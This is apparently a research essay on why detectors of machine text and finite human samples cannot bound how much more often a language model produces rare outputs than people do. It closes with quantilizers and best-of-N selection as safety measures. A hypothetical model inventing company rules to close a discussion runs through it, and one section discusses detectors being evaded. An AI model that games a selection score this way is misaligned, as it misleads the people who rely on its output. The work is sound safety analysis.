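A one-token text therefore scores 0.92 if its token is the model's top choice. If the text has 100 tokens, all top choices, and the model's predictions are the same at every position, the numerator is 100 times as large but the standard deviation is only 10 times as large, so the score is 9.2.

Fast-DetectGPT took about 4 minutes on a set of texts that took DetectGPT 22 hours, and it was more accurate. When five open models each scored their own text, its average AUROC was 0.989, compared with 0.955 for DetectGPT. When smaller open models had to score text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, its average AUROC was 0.934, compared with 0.723 for DetectGPT.

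### Why a model's own samples score zero

In the example, a model sampled at temperature 1 picks the first token half the time, the second 30% of the time and the third 20%. Its average score is 0.46 − 0.14 − 0.32 = 0.

The same holds for any predictions. By definition, μ_j is the average log probability of a token drawn from the model at position j, so in text sampled from the model at temperature 1, the difference between the actual log probability and μ_j averages zero, whatever came before. The numerator for a whole text therefore averages exactly zero, though the full score can average slightly more or less because the standard deviation also varies between texts. A high score means the text is more probable than the model's typical output, and sampling at temperature 1 rarely produces such text.

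This conflicts with the original results of Bao and colleagues, who report that machine text typically scores about 3 and human text about 0. Samples from the scoring model's full distribution could not average 3, but truncation would explain the score. If the model in the example never picks the third token, its probabilities for the other two rise to 0.625 and 0.375, and a text of 100 tokens scores 4.0 on average. Hugging Face's widely used generation software kept only the 50 most probable tokens by default, so the original samples may have been truncated this way. When Bao and colleagues deliberately kept only the top 40, the average AUROC was 0.992, hardly different from the main result.

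Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) provide the clearest test of how sampling affects the score in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*. They had Llama-3.2-3B, a pretrained model, write counterparts to 2,000 human texts under 37 sampling settings, then computed the scores with the same model and its post-trained version. The human texts had a perplexity of 14.3.

| Sampling setting | Perplexity of the model's text | AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT |
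|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.94 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.89 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.87 |
| Top-k, 1,000 | 73.7 | 0.76 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.37 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.17 |

The AUROC passes through 0.5, the level of guessing, between temperatures of 0.9 and 1.1, as we would expect if human text and the model's samples both score near zero. At higher temperatures, the detector ranks most human texts as more machine-like than the model's own samples. Across all settings, accuracy fell as the model's entropy on the text rose (a correlation of −0.94). It had almost no correlation (0.05) with the total variation distance between the model's original and adjusted predictions, so accuracy does not measure how far the sampling rule changed the distribution.

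At a temperature of 1, the model's text had a perplexity of 38, well above that of human text. This is the same excess of improbable text that Cao and colleagues found in other pretrained models. Such text has a low curvature score, so searching near the likelihood peaks would miss the excess in a pretrained model sampled without truncation.

### The missing human distribution

To see what curvature leaves out, suppose that the scoring model's probabilities are exactly Q. The log ratio of a text, minus the average log ratio of its rewrites, is then

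ln r(x) − E[ln r(x̃)] = {ln Q(x) − E[ln Q(x̃)]} − {ln P(x) − E[ln P(x̃)]}

The first pair of braces contains DetectGPT's d, and the second contains the same quantity for people, which no one can compute. Using d alone to measure excess assumes that the second quantity is zero, meaning that people are on average as likely to write the rewrites as the original.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a peak may reveal a model's preference for one phrasing that is "roughly arbitrary, by human standards". If people have no such preference, which is sometimes a reasonable assumption, the model gives that phrasing more probability relative to its rewrites than people do. Even then, d shows only that the ratio of model probability to human probability is higher for the text than for its rewrites. If the model rarely produces text on the topic, it could still give both the text and its rewrites less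 probability than people do.

A peak in the model's likelihood is not evidence of overweighting if people share the model's preference. Consider a phrase of ten tokens in which every token is the model's top choice, with a probability of 0.5. Its Fast-DetectGPT score is 2.9, regardless of how often people write it. If people choose each token with a probability of 0.4, the model produces the phrase 9.3 times as often as they do. If that probability is 0.6, the model produces the phrase only 0.16 times as often as people do, so the phrase is underweighted.

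The reverse error is more serious for someone looking for rare excesses. If each kind of reply in the email example is a single token, the scores are:

| Reply kind | Ratio Q/P | Fast-DetectGPT score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting (A) | 1.17 | +0.52 |
| Proposing another time (B) | 0.83 | −0.76 |
| Asking for the reason (C) | 0.39 | −3.09 |
| Refusing flatly (D) | 1 | −7.67 |
| Citing an invented company rule (E) | 101 | −4.78 |

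The model produces E only 1% of the time, so E scores low even though its ratio is by far the highest. A detector that flags high scores would flag acceptances first and invented rules fourth. In a real email, citing a rule might be an improbable choice followed by many predictable words, so the total score could be high or low.

Error guarantees have the same gap. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) treats the numerator as a sum of steps that each average zero. A version of the central limit theorem then gives a threshold that controls how often the detector misses machine text, using only the model's probabilities. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) points out that neither Fast-DetectGPT nor AdaDetectGPT controls how often it flags human text, which depends on P.

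### Does a second model supply the ratio?

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) introduces Binoculars, a detector that uses two models to correct for a missing prompt, not to compare Q with P. When GPT-4 wrote a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the text had high perplexity when measured without the prompt, because "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely occur together. A detector that looks only for low perplexity would classify the text as human.

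Binoculars therefore divides the text's surprise by the surprise one would expect in that context. With S₁ as the scoring model and S₂ as the second model, the score is

Σ_j [−ln S₁(x_j)] / Σ_j [−Σ_v S₂(v) ln S₁(v)]

where v runs over every possible token at position j, and both models see the text so far. The numerator is how surprising S₁ finds the tokens in the text. The denominator is how surprising S₁ finds the tokens that S₂ would choose. A low score suggests machine text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901. Hans and colleagues used the post-trained version of Falcon-7B as S₁ and the pretrained version as S₂, and detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts in their datasets while flagging only 0.01% of human ones.

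Binoculars is closely related to Fast-DetectGPT, but it divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts, and it takes the alternatives from a different model, S₂. Text sampled from S₂ at temperature 1 should score about 1, which is also roughly the average for human text. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, Binoculars reversed even more abruptly than Fast-DetectGPT, and its AUROC fell from 0.94 at a temperature of 0.9 to 0.02 at 1.1.

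Binoculars would not give the ratio of S₁'s probability for a token to people's, even if S₂ imitated people perfectly. Suppose S₁ gives three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and people choose them with probabilities of 0.4, 0.599 and 0.001. The ratio is about 0.5 for the second token and 300 for the third. Both tokens get the same score, though, because the numerator uses only S₁ and the denominator is the same whichever token the writer chose.

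A log ratio, ln S₁(x) − ln S₂(x), would require the probability that each model gives to the actual text. If S₁ is a post-trained model and S₂ is its pretrained version, anyone with the weights can compute this exactly, even for rare text. It would show what post-training made more common. But if both versions overproduce invented company rules equally, the excess cancels out.

### Human text near peaks and strange text far from them

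Human writing can lie on a likelihood peak when a model has memorised it. The US Constitution scored 0.76 on Binoculars, well within the machine range, and two more of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried also fell below the threshold. They argue that this is correct behaviour for a machine-text detector, because a model is likely to produce such text. But the score is not enough to measure excess probability. People also reproduce the Constitution word for word, and the score doesn't show whether they do so more or less often than the model.

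Formulaic or simple writing does not necessarily have the same effect. Binoculars correctly labelled 99.67% of essays by people learning English, and fixing the essays' grammar did not change that figure. Whether a person's text lies near a peak probably depends more on whether the model has learned that wording than on how simple it is.

Random strings are the opposite case. Hans and colleagues drew random tokens from Falcon's vocabulary, and the resulting strings averaged 1.35 on Binoculars, further from the machine range than human writing. They explain, correctly, that a trained model is extremely unlikely to produce such strings. People are even less likely to produce them. If real models overestimate the probability of random strings, as LeBrun and colleagues' learner mostly did, these strings have high ratios of model to human probability, yet Binoculars places them at the human end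 of its scale.

### Scoring with a different model

The derivation of a zero score assumes the scoring model wrote the text. Usually another model has to do the scoring, because most companies don't reveal full next-token probabilities. A high score then means the text is more probable than the scoring model's typical output, so the score depends on both models. For example, a post-trained model that prefers predictable wording can score high even when sampled at temperature 1. Bao and colleagues suspect that this is why Fast-DetectGPT detected ChatGPT (an average AUROC of 0.96) better than the original GPT-3 (0.87), which had no such training.

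The choice of scoring model has a large effect. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Glimpse*, applied Fast-DetectGPT to text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3, and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are the average AUROCs:

| Scoring model | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B, with alternatives from GPT-J | 0.91 |
| Phi-2 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.95 |
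| GPT-4 | 0.96 |

For the last two, they estimated the full predictions from the few top probabilities that the companies' interfaces returned. The human and machine texts and the true ratios were the same in every row. Only the scoring model changed, yet accuracy ranged from mediocre to excellent. Newer open models did worse than GPT-Neo, which dates from 2021.

Fast-DetectGPT has also done much worse on newer text. Fu, Guo and Li (2025), in *DetectAnyLLM*, built a benchmark from the output of 17 models, 13 of them proprietary, in five kinds of writing. With GPT-Neo as the scoring model, the AUROCs were:

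| Method | Model continues a human opening | Model polishes human text | Model paraphrases human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

These results do not show that the newer models imitate people better, because the text may just not be unusually probable under GPT-Neo. Some prompts also asked for a particular style, which would make the wording less predictable. And when a model only polishes a draft, much of the human wording remains.

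Diffusion language models have no next-token predictions for Fast-DetectGPT to use, because they fill in many hidden tokens at once and revise them over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (Tarım and Onan, 2025) compared LLaDA, a diffusion model, with LLaMA, which writes from left to right. Both models generated text from 500 scientific papers at temperature 0, and the paper used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the results.

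| Task | Human abstracts | LLaDA | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the abstract | 43.0 | 44.6 | 18.4 |
| Write an abstract from the title | 43.0 | 17.3 | 25.3 |

Tarım and Onan conclude that diffusion text can evade detectors designed for ordinary models. The first row supports this, but in the second row, LLaDA's text is the most predictable. LLaDA's rephrasings also kept more of the original wording than LLaMA's, so their human-like perplexity may come partly from the human authors. Tarım and Onan did not run a curvature detector, and perplexity is only a rough substitute for one, since it doesn't account for how uncertain the scoring model was at each token.

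Fu and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by training the scoring model on pairs of human and machine texts. The training pushes the Fast-DetectGPT scores of human texts towards 0 and those of machine texts towards 100, and it does not require the model to remain good at predicting language. The AUROC rose to 0.95 for continuations, 0.93 for polished text and 0.92 for paraphrases. The formula is unchanged, but the score is now the output of a discriminator that has learned about P from a finite sample of human writing, not the curvature of a language model.

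## Why can finite human data not bound the largest ratio?

Every estimate of the ratio Q/P depends on a finite sample of human writing, as do the scores of Fu and colleagues' trained detector. A sample can give a lower bound on the ratio for a text, but it can give an upper bound only if it contains that text, and it usually doesn't contain rare text.

### What a zero count shows

Suppose that 1,000 human replies to the meeting email contain no invented company rule (E). If people cited such rules in more than 0.3% of replies, at least 95% of samples this large would contain one. So we can be 95% confident that P(E) is below 0.003. The model's probability for E, 0.0101, is easy to measure, so the ratio is at least about 3.4.

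An upper limit on the ratio requires a lower limit on P(E), and a count of zero provides none:

| P(E) | Chance that 1,000 human replies contain no E | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 5% | 3.4 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 101 |
| 0.000000001 | 99.9999% | about 10 million |
| 0 | 100% | infinite |

In the last three rows, a sample would usually not contain E, so not seeing E gives almost no reason to prefer a ratio of 101 to a ratio of 10 million.

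If one of the 1,000 replies cites an invented rule, P(E) is at least about 0.00005 with 95% confidence, because a rarer event would appear in fewer than 5% of samples of this size. The ratio is then at most about 200. But in the example, only one sample in ten contains such a reply.

To have a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability p at least once, we need about 3/p texts. Suppose the model gives an event probability q, and we want to know whether the ratio of model to human probability exceeds R. The ratio equals R when the human probability is q/R, so we need about 3R/q human texts. If the model produces the event once in 10,000 texts and R is 10, we need about 300,000 human texts.

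In 300,000 human texts, an absence is good evidence that the ratio is above 10. One sighting is still not evidence that the ratio is below 10, because it is compatible with ratios up to almost 600. Confirming that the ratio is below 10 takes seven sightings, and we would expect that many only if the true ratio were about 4.

### Unnamed events and prompts with one reply

Someone who already suspects invented rules can count them. The largest ratio may belong to a kind of reply that nobody has thought of.

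Suppose that the model's output divides into 10,000 kinds, each with a probability of 0.0001, and we want to check that no kind has a ratio above 10. If the human probability of every kind were 0.00001, the lowest this limit allows, we would need about 1.2 million human texts for a 95% chance of seeing all the kinds. That is only four times as many as for one kind. The bigger difficulty is that nobody has a list that separates every kind that matters, and a finer list has smaller probabilities, which take more texts to check. Checking single texts takes far more data. One sentence that LeBrun and colleagues sampled had a probability of about 10^-26 under their target model. If a model gave a sentence that probability, checking whether its ratio exceeds 10 would take about 3 × 10^27 human sentences.

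Most collections of human writing also contain only one reply to each prompt. Researchers can learn very little from one reply about what else people might have written, so they have to pool prompts, and a pooled ratio is an average. Suppose the model invents a rule in 1% of its replies to every prompt, and people do so in 0.1% of theirs overall. The pooled ratio is 10. But all the human cases might come from a tenth of the prompts, where people invent rules 1% of the time. The ratio is then 1 on those prompts and infinite on all the others. Unless something visible distinguishes those prompts, researchers with one reply per prompt can't tell this case from a ratio of 10 on every prompt.

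### Estimating the total probability of unseen text

Even if we can't estimate the human probability of each unseen text, we might estimate their total probability, the missing mass. LeBrun and colleagues used the Good–Turing estimator, which is the share of items that occur exactly once. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, explain it as a form of cross-validation. We remove each text in turn and check whether it also appears among the rest. If it occurs only once, it won't, so it would have been new to someone who had only the rest. The share of such texts therefore estimates the chance that the next text will be new.

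The estimate's absolute error is small for any distribution. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for a sample of n. If 2,000 of 10,000 short replies occur only once, the missing mass is about 20%, with a typical error of at most 0.8 percentage points.

A ratio depends on relative error, though, and Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator of the missing mass becomes accurate in relative terms for every distribution. Their proof starts with a distribution in which each outcome is half as likely as the one before, then splits each outcome after the first into two versions, one with a quarter of its probability and the other with three quarters. Two such distributions can differ only in which version of one rare outcome is more likely. Both can produce the same sample, containing every outcome up to and including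 the first version of that rare one and nothing beyond it. Any estimator must then give the same answer for both, but the true missing masses differ by a ratio of 7 to 5. Mossel and Ohannessian choose a series of ever larger sample sizes at which such a sample keeps a fixed positive chance of occurring, so collecting more data does not solve the problem.

The theorem is less damaging for language than it sounds. The chance it establishes is only 0.0002, though the proof was not optimized to raise that number, and a factor of 7/5 matters little when the concern is a ratio of 101. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) also shows that Good–Turing becomes accurate in relative terms for distributions with heavy enough tails. Roughly, this requires that the number of items occurring exactly once keep growing with the sample, as it usually does for words.

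A more serious limitation is that the method estimates only a total. Suppose the model gives 30% of its probability to replies that are missing from the human sample, and the missing mass is 20%. The ratio for all the missing replies together is 1.5. Now suppose one of them has a probability of 0.001 under the model. Its human probability is probably below 0.0003, or it would have appeared among the 10,000 replies, so its ratio is probably at least 3.3. The ratio could also be a million, because the sample doesn't show how people divide their 20% among the missing replies.

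For long texts, even the total is uninformative. Every text in the sample occurs once, so the estimated missing mass is 100%, which is roughly correct. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends Good–Turing to this case by counting a text as new only if no other text in the sample lies within a chosen distance of it. This estimates how often people write something unlike anything in the sample, but it is still a total, so it doesn't show whether people sometimes write the model's strange texts.

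### Why no method can guarantee a cap

No method can guarantee a finite cap on the largest ratio from finite human data if it must work for every possible human distribution. Suppose a procedure examines n human texts and reports a cap that is valid at least 95% of the time, whatever the human distribution is. Some set of texts has a total human probability below 1/(100n) and a model probability above zero. One long email is usually enough. Now suppose a second population writes as people do, except that it never writes that email. The ratio on the email is infinite for this population, so the procedure must report an infinite cap at least 95% of the time. But at least 99% of samples from real people don't contain the email, and those samples look just like samples from the second population. The procedure must therefore report an infinite cap for real people at least 94% of the time.

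Even if the model matched the human distribution perfectly, so that Q equalled P, no finite sample of human text would be enough to show that the largest ratio is below a million.

Researchers who study privacy have met the same obstacle. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one person's record in a database multiplies the probability of any published output by at most a fixed factor, which caps the largest ratio between the two output distributions. Gilbert and McMillan (2018) prove in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* that if a tester can see only an algorithm's outputs, no number of runs is enough to verify this guarantee. A collection of human emails is even more limiting, because a tester can rerun an algorithm at will but nobody can rerun the people who wrote the emails.

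KL divergence depends less on rare events than the largest ratio does, but it still cannot be estimated reliably without assumptions. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) prove in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that any estimator has infinite worst-case squared error at every sample size, even with only two possible outcomes. Liu and colleagues relied on this result.

Their example also applies to a model that produces two kinds of reply equally often. In one human population, people write the first kind once in 20,000 replies. In another, they write it with probability e^-10,000. A sample of 1,000 human replies lacks the first kind 95% of the time in the first population and practically always in the second. KL(Q|P) is 4.3 nats in the first population and about 5,000 in the second. Any estimate from a sample without the first kind is therefore off by at least about 2,500 nats for one of the two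 populations. More extreme probabilities can make this error arbitrarily large.

KL divergence and the largest ratio belong to one family, the Rényi divergences. The divergence of order α is

D_α(Q|P) = [1/(α − 1)] ln Σ Q(x)^α / P(x)^(α−1)

As α approaches 1 this becomes KL(Q|P), and as α grows without limit it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. It never falls as α rises. The email example shows how the rare kind takes over:

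| Order α | Divergence in nats | Equivalent ratio, e^D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.07 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.32 | 10 |
| 10 | 4.10 | 61 |
| infinite | 4.62 | 101 |

A divergence of finite order is never greater than the log of the largest ratio, so any valid lower limit on the divergence is also a lower limit on that log. *DP-Auditorium* (2023), a software library, uses this fact to detect algorithms that violate their privacy guarantees. But a small divergence of order 2 doesn't show that the largest ratio is small.

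*On the Complexity of Estimating Renyi Divergences* (Skorski, 2017) shows that the number of samples needed to estimate a divergence of any fixed order above 1 has no general limit, because it depends on how small the probabilities in the denominator are. The result requires the denominator to be known exactly and the samples to come from the numerator. With a known model and sampled people, it therefore covers P/Q, which measures what the model omits, and doesn't apply directly to Q/P. It also doesn't cover infinite order, but the argument about the missing email is enough for Q/P at that order.

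The easiest denominator to work with is a uniform distribution, which gives every outcome the same known probability. Estimating the divergence then means estimating Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out the sampled distribution is. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Rényi Entropy Estimation* (Wang, October 2026) determines how many samples this takes for all non-integer orders, up to a constant factor. For orders above 1, the number of samples grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outcomes. For the 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens, that means roughly 10^467 samples. Real writing is concentrated on a tiny fraction of those texts, but this figure is for the worst case, which a guarantee for every distribution has to cover.

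### How large an excess a sample can certify

Lower limits on the ratio are possible, as the zero count showed, but they can't be very high. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) consider the case where one distribution is known exactly and the other only through N samples, as when someone has a model's weights and a collection of human writing. They prove that a valid lower limit on KL(Q|P) will almost never exceed ln N. Specifically, if a method's limit is guaranteed to be correct with probability 1 − δ for every pair of distributions, then that limit is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

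The proof mixes a little model text into the human text:

1. Replace each human text, with probability 1/N, by one from the model. In the mixed population every text has at least 1/N of its probability under the model, so no ratio exceeds N and the KL divergence is at most ln N.
2. Draw N texts from the mixed population. At least a quarter of the time, none of them comes from the model, and the sample is then an ordinary human sample.
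3. Suppose the method often reported more than ln N for ordinary human samples. It would then do so too often for the mixed population as well, where that answer is wrong.

The same steps show that nobody can use N human texts to certify a largest ratio above N. If one in every N texts in the baseline came from the model, the ratio could never exceed N, and a person with N texts usually can't rule out that much contamination.

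Long texts easily exceed the limit. Jumelet and Zuidema measured a KL(P|Q) of roughly 0.05 nats per token between their small model and its grammar. If KL(Q|P) is about as large, a text of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 50 nats. Certifying 50 nats takes at least e^50 human texts, or about 5 × 10^21, which is more than 600 billion for each person alive. Even the 20 nats at which Rhodes and colleagues saw the density-chasm problem would take almost 500 million texts.

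The same limit applies to closed models. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, state it for the case where both distributions are known only from samples. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a well-known 2018 paper that had claimed a much smaller sample was enough for a neural estimator.

These limits apply to methods that assume nothing about the distributions. A researcher can still estimate a divergence of 50 nats by, say, measuring 0.05 nats per token on short passages and multiplying by 1,000 tokens. But this estimate assumes that later tokens behave like earlier ones, which the sample can't confirm.

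Another paper from October 2026, *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, extends the argument to estimating which of two distributions a third is closer to. Suppose we use the difference between two KL divergences to measure whether a model's emails are closer to those of office workers or those of students. If each divergence is 50 nats and we have N emails from each group, applying the mixing argument to each group in turn shows that a valid interval for the difference is usually at least 100 − 2 ln N nats wide. With a million emails from each group, that minimum width is still about 72 nats.

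*Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* states this limit for a different case, where the two distributions being compared are known and the samples come from the third. The limit can't hold in general for that case, because if two known models' log probabilities never differ by more than one nat on any text, their average log ratio lies between −1 and 1 even without samples, however far people are from both models. For the case of the two groups of writers, the paper proves only a much weaker limit, a width of 100/N nats.

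*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) analyses an estimator of KL divergence whose average exceeds the true value by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any sample size and however extreme the ratios are. This guarantee doesn't let us bound the largest ratio from human data, because it limits only overestimation. The estimate can never exceed ln N, where N is the sample size, so for a divergence of 50 nats it would fall far short with any realistic sample. The estimator also requires the ratio for each sampled text, at least up to a constant factor. That ratio is available in the paper's application, where a model's outputs are reweighted by a known reward, but for human writing it is the unknown we are trying to estimate.

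### Assumptions that would supply a cap

A cap on the ratio therefore has to come partly from something other than the sample.

The most direct assumption is that no ratio exceeds some cap f. Bu and colleagues show that, with k kinds of text, KL(Q|P) can then be estimated once the human sample is much larger than k × f / ln k. For 1,000 kinds and a cap of 100, that figure is about 14,500, ignoring constants. A sample of the required size is practical to collect, but this method can't test whether the largest ratio is below 100, because it assumes so from the start.

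A weaker assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar texts have similar ratios. Human texts near a rare one then provide evidence about it. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (2020) shows that, under its conditions, an estimator based on distances to nearest neighbours is close to the best possible. Bu and colleagues point out that distributions over discrete items need not be smooth, since neighbouring items can have very different probabilities. For example, "Rule 12 requires two days' notice" may be an ordinary reply in a company that has such a rule. Changing 12 to 13 may turn it into an invented rule that hardly anyone would cite, yet most embeddings would place the two replies very close together.

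Coarse categories avoid small human probabilities. If 10 of 1,000 human replies fall into a category, its human probability is at least 0.0054 with 95% confidence. If the model's probability for the category is 0.01, the ratio is at most about 1.8. A modest sample can bound the ratios for all of a few dozen common categories in this way. But each bound covers only the category as a whole. Extending it to the texts inside requires assuming that the ratio is about the same throughout the category, and this assumption can fail badly, as it did when E was grouped with requests for a reason (C).

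Gilbert and McMillan examine a different compromise, which tolerates a small violation by requiring Q(S) to be at most R × P(S) + δ for every set of texts S, instead of at most R × P(S). A tester can verify this weaker condition from samples, but the number of samples needed grows with the number of possible outputs and is at least about 1/δ². With δ = 0.001, that is at least about a million samples. δ must also be smaller than the excess we want to catch. Invented rules have an excess mass of 0.01, so with δ = 0.01 they would pass even if R were 1.

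They also find that, if no output has a very small probability, a tester can verify the original promise given a full description of both distributions, even if the description comes from an untrusted source. A language model could supply a description of human writing, but the tester may reject any description that isn't exactly right, and many human texts have very small probabilities.

Tail extrapolation uses common events to predict rare ones. Suppose raters grade how dishonest each human reply is, and 10% of replies reach grade 1, 1% reach grade 2 and 0.1% reach grade 3. If the pattern continued, one in a million would reach grade 6. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no method can extrapolate reliably without assumptions about the distribution, because the probability of exceeding the largest value in the sample is as hard to learn as the missing mass. They also prove that this probability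 can be learned if the distribution belongs to a simple family such as the geometric one, where a single number fixes the whole tail and the common outcomes determine that number.

The extrapolated ratio therefore depends mostly on the assumption. The assumption may suit word frequencies, whose tails researchers have studied over many orders of magnitude, but there is less reason to trust it for conduct. For example, fear of dismissal might stop almost everyone at grade 4, which would make the true ratio at grade 6 far higher than the extrapolated one.

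Human ratings of plausibility, such as those Hashimoto and colleagues collected, could replace counts. To use them to cap the ratio, we have to assume that they still track log frequency for texts a thousand or a million times rarer than the ones the team checked. Testing this would require the counts that the ratings are meant to replace. Raters also judge how normal a text seems, which is not the same as how often people write it. They might rate an invented excuse as very odd even if many employees send one now and then.

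### Collecting human replies where the event is likely

Someone who knows in advance which event to look for can sample where it is most common. Suppose 1% of meeting requests clash with something the recipient badly wants to attend, and people invent a rule in 1% of their replies to those requests and never otherwise. The overall probability is 0.0001, so it takes a random sample of about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the sample includes only replies to the clashing requests, about 300 are enough.

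This produces the lower limit on P(E) that a cap requires:

P(E) ≥ P(situation) × P(E | situation)

The inequality holds whatever people do in other situations. If 3,000 replies to awkward requests contained 30 invented rules, we could be 95% confident that P(E) is at least about 0.00007 and the ratio at most about 140. The true ratio is 101. A random sample would need about 300,000 replies to give as tight a bound.

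Methods for estimating rare outputs of models use a similar idea. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several on small transformers, including some that search for inputs likely to produce a chosen token and then correct the estimate for the search. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They report that the search-based methods often find no suitable input for the rarest tokens and return an estimate of zero. Their method divides the rare event into stages, estimates the chance of reaching each stage from the one before, and multiplies these chances. It uses the model's internal activity to move from stage to stage.

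These methods estimate Q more precisely, which matters when the model produces a harmful text once in a billion samples, but they leave P unknown. Even if Q(E) were known exactly, a human sample without E would put no upper limit on the ratio.

Estimating in stages could also work for people, to a limited extent. If one human reply in 100 begins by mentioning company policy, researchers could give many people such an opening, ask them to finish the email, and multiply the share who invent a rule by 0.01. The result would estimate how often people mention company policy and then invent a rule. It would be accurate only if people finish a stranger's email as they would finish their own.

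Any study like this must assume that participants behave as they would at work. They may invent fewer rules because they know researchers are watching, which would make the estimate of P(E) too low and the cap on the ratio too high. They may also invent more rules because their jobs aren't at risk, which would make the cap too low.

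## What does an undetected excess do to a system that selects from the model?

Finite human data cannot set an upper limit on the ratio of model to human probability, so an imitation model may have an excess that its designer doesn't know about. In the email example, an invented company rule (E) appears in 1% of replies if the system sends them without selection. But if the system generates many replies and sends the one with the highest score, and the score favours invented rules, nearly every reply it sends may contain one.

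### The guarantee when people supply the candidates

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring option. Let c(x) be the harm that output x does beyond anything the score takes into account, and suppose it is never negative. Because a quantilizer keeps only the top fraction q of its base distribution, it multiplies the probabilities of those outputs by 1/q to make them sum to one. If people are the base and S is the distribution of the quantilizer's outputs, then for every x

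S(x) ≤ P(x)/q

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves this as a lemma. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and summing over all outputs gives Taylor's guarantee:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of people

The designer doesn't need to know which outputs are harmful, only that people rarely produce them.

Even with a perfect base, Carey shows that the guarantee weakens by b(1/q − 1) if outputs can also have hidden benefits of up to b. When q is 0.01, that is 99b. The guarantee weakens because the hidden harms and benefits of people's outputs may have balanced out, and selection can discard the benefits. If the hidden benefits have no limit, only plain imitation still has a guarantee. Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee, as MIRI acknowledges. If a harmful plan takes five decisions and the system selects from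 the top tenth at each one, the plan can become 100,000 times as likely.

### The correction when a model supplies them

With a model as the base, the lemma limits S(x) to Q(x)/q, which equals r(x) × P(x)/q. If the ratio is at most R on every harmful output, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (R/q) × expected harm of people

For an exact factor, R can be the model's expected harm divided by people's. This is the average ratio of the model's probability to people's over harmful outputs, with each output weighted by its contribution to people's expected harm. The ratio on harmless outputs does not affect R. If people's expected harm is zero and the model's is not, no finite factor exists.

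Suppose that E is the only harmful kind of reply and that it scores highest, perhaps because it ends the discussion.

| Fraction kept, q | Probability of E, selecting from people | Probability of E, selecting from the model | Excess mass on E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |

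At q = 0.01, a designer who trusted the original guarantee would expect at most one invented rule in a hundred replies. But invented rules make up 1.01% of the model's output, so they fill the whole top 1%, and every reply the system sends contains one. Selection has increased the excess mass from one percentage point to 99.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions would come from, and warns that stronger selection will seem to improve performance until a "(possibly sudden) failure". In the example, the average score keeps rising as q falls from 1 to 0.01, so someone watching only the score would see steady progress.

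The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a simple approximation, which is to draw 1/q outputs from a model trained on human text and return the best. This is best-of-N sampling with N = 1/q, and it can make an output at most N times as likely as it was in a single draw. Best-of-100 would return E about 1% of the time if the outputs came from people and 64% of the time if they came from the model.

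The order of the steps also matters. In the 2019 paper's experiments, Carey selected the best human demonstrations, then trained a system to imitate them. In the email example, E makes up 1% of the top hundredth of human replies. If a model trained on those replies added one percentage point to E, the system would send it 2% of the time instead of always, because selection would no longer multiply the model's error. The drawback is that selecting first leaves little data for training. At q = 0.01, only 38 of the 3,835 demonstrations for one task, a simulated hopping robot, remain.

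In the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation. In the driving task and video pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although pinball was the only task to which the guarantee applied. In all three tasks, they beat a system that simply maximised the score. Carey notes that learned quantilizers only approximate the distribution in the theory, which may invalidate the guarantee.

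### Measuring the excess where the score is high

If the score ranked E lowest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would never send it, and the ratio of 101 would cause no harm. The damaged sequences to which LeBrun and colleagues' learner gave too much probability would probably be harmless too, since any sensible score would rank gibberish near the bottom.

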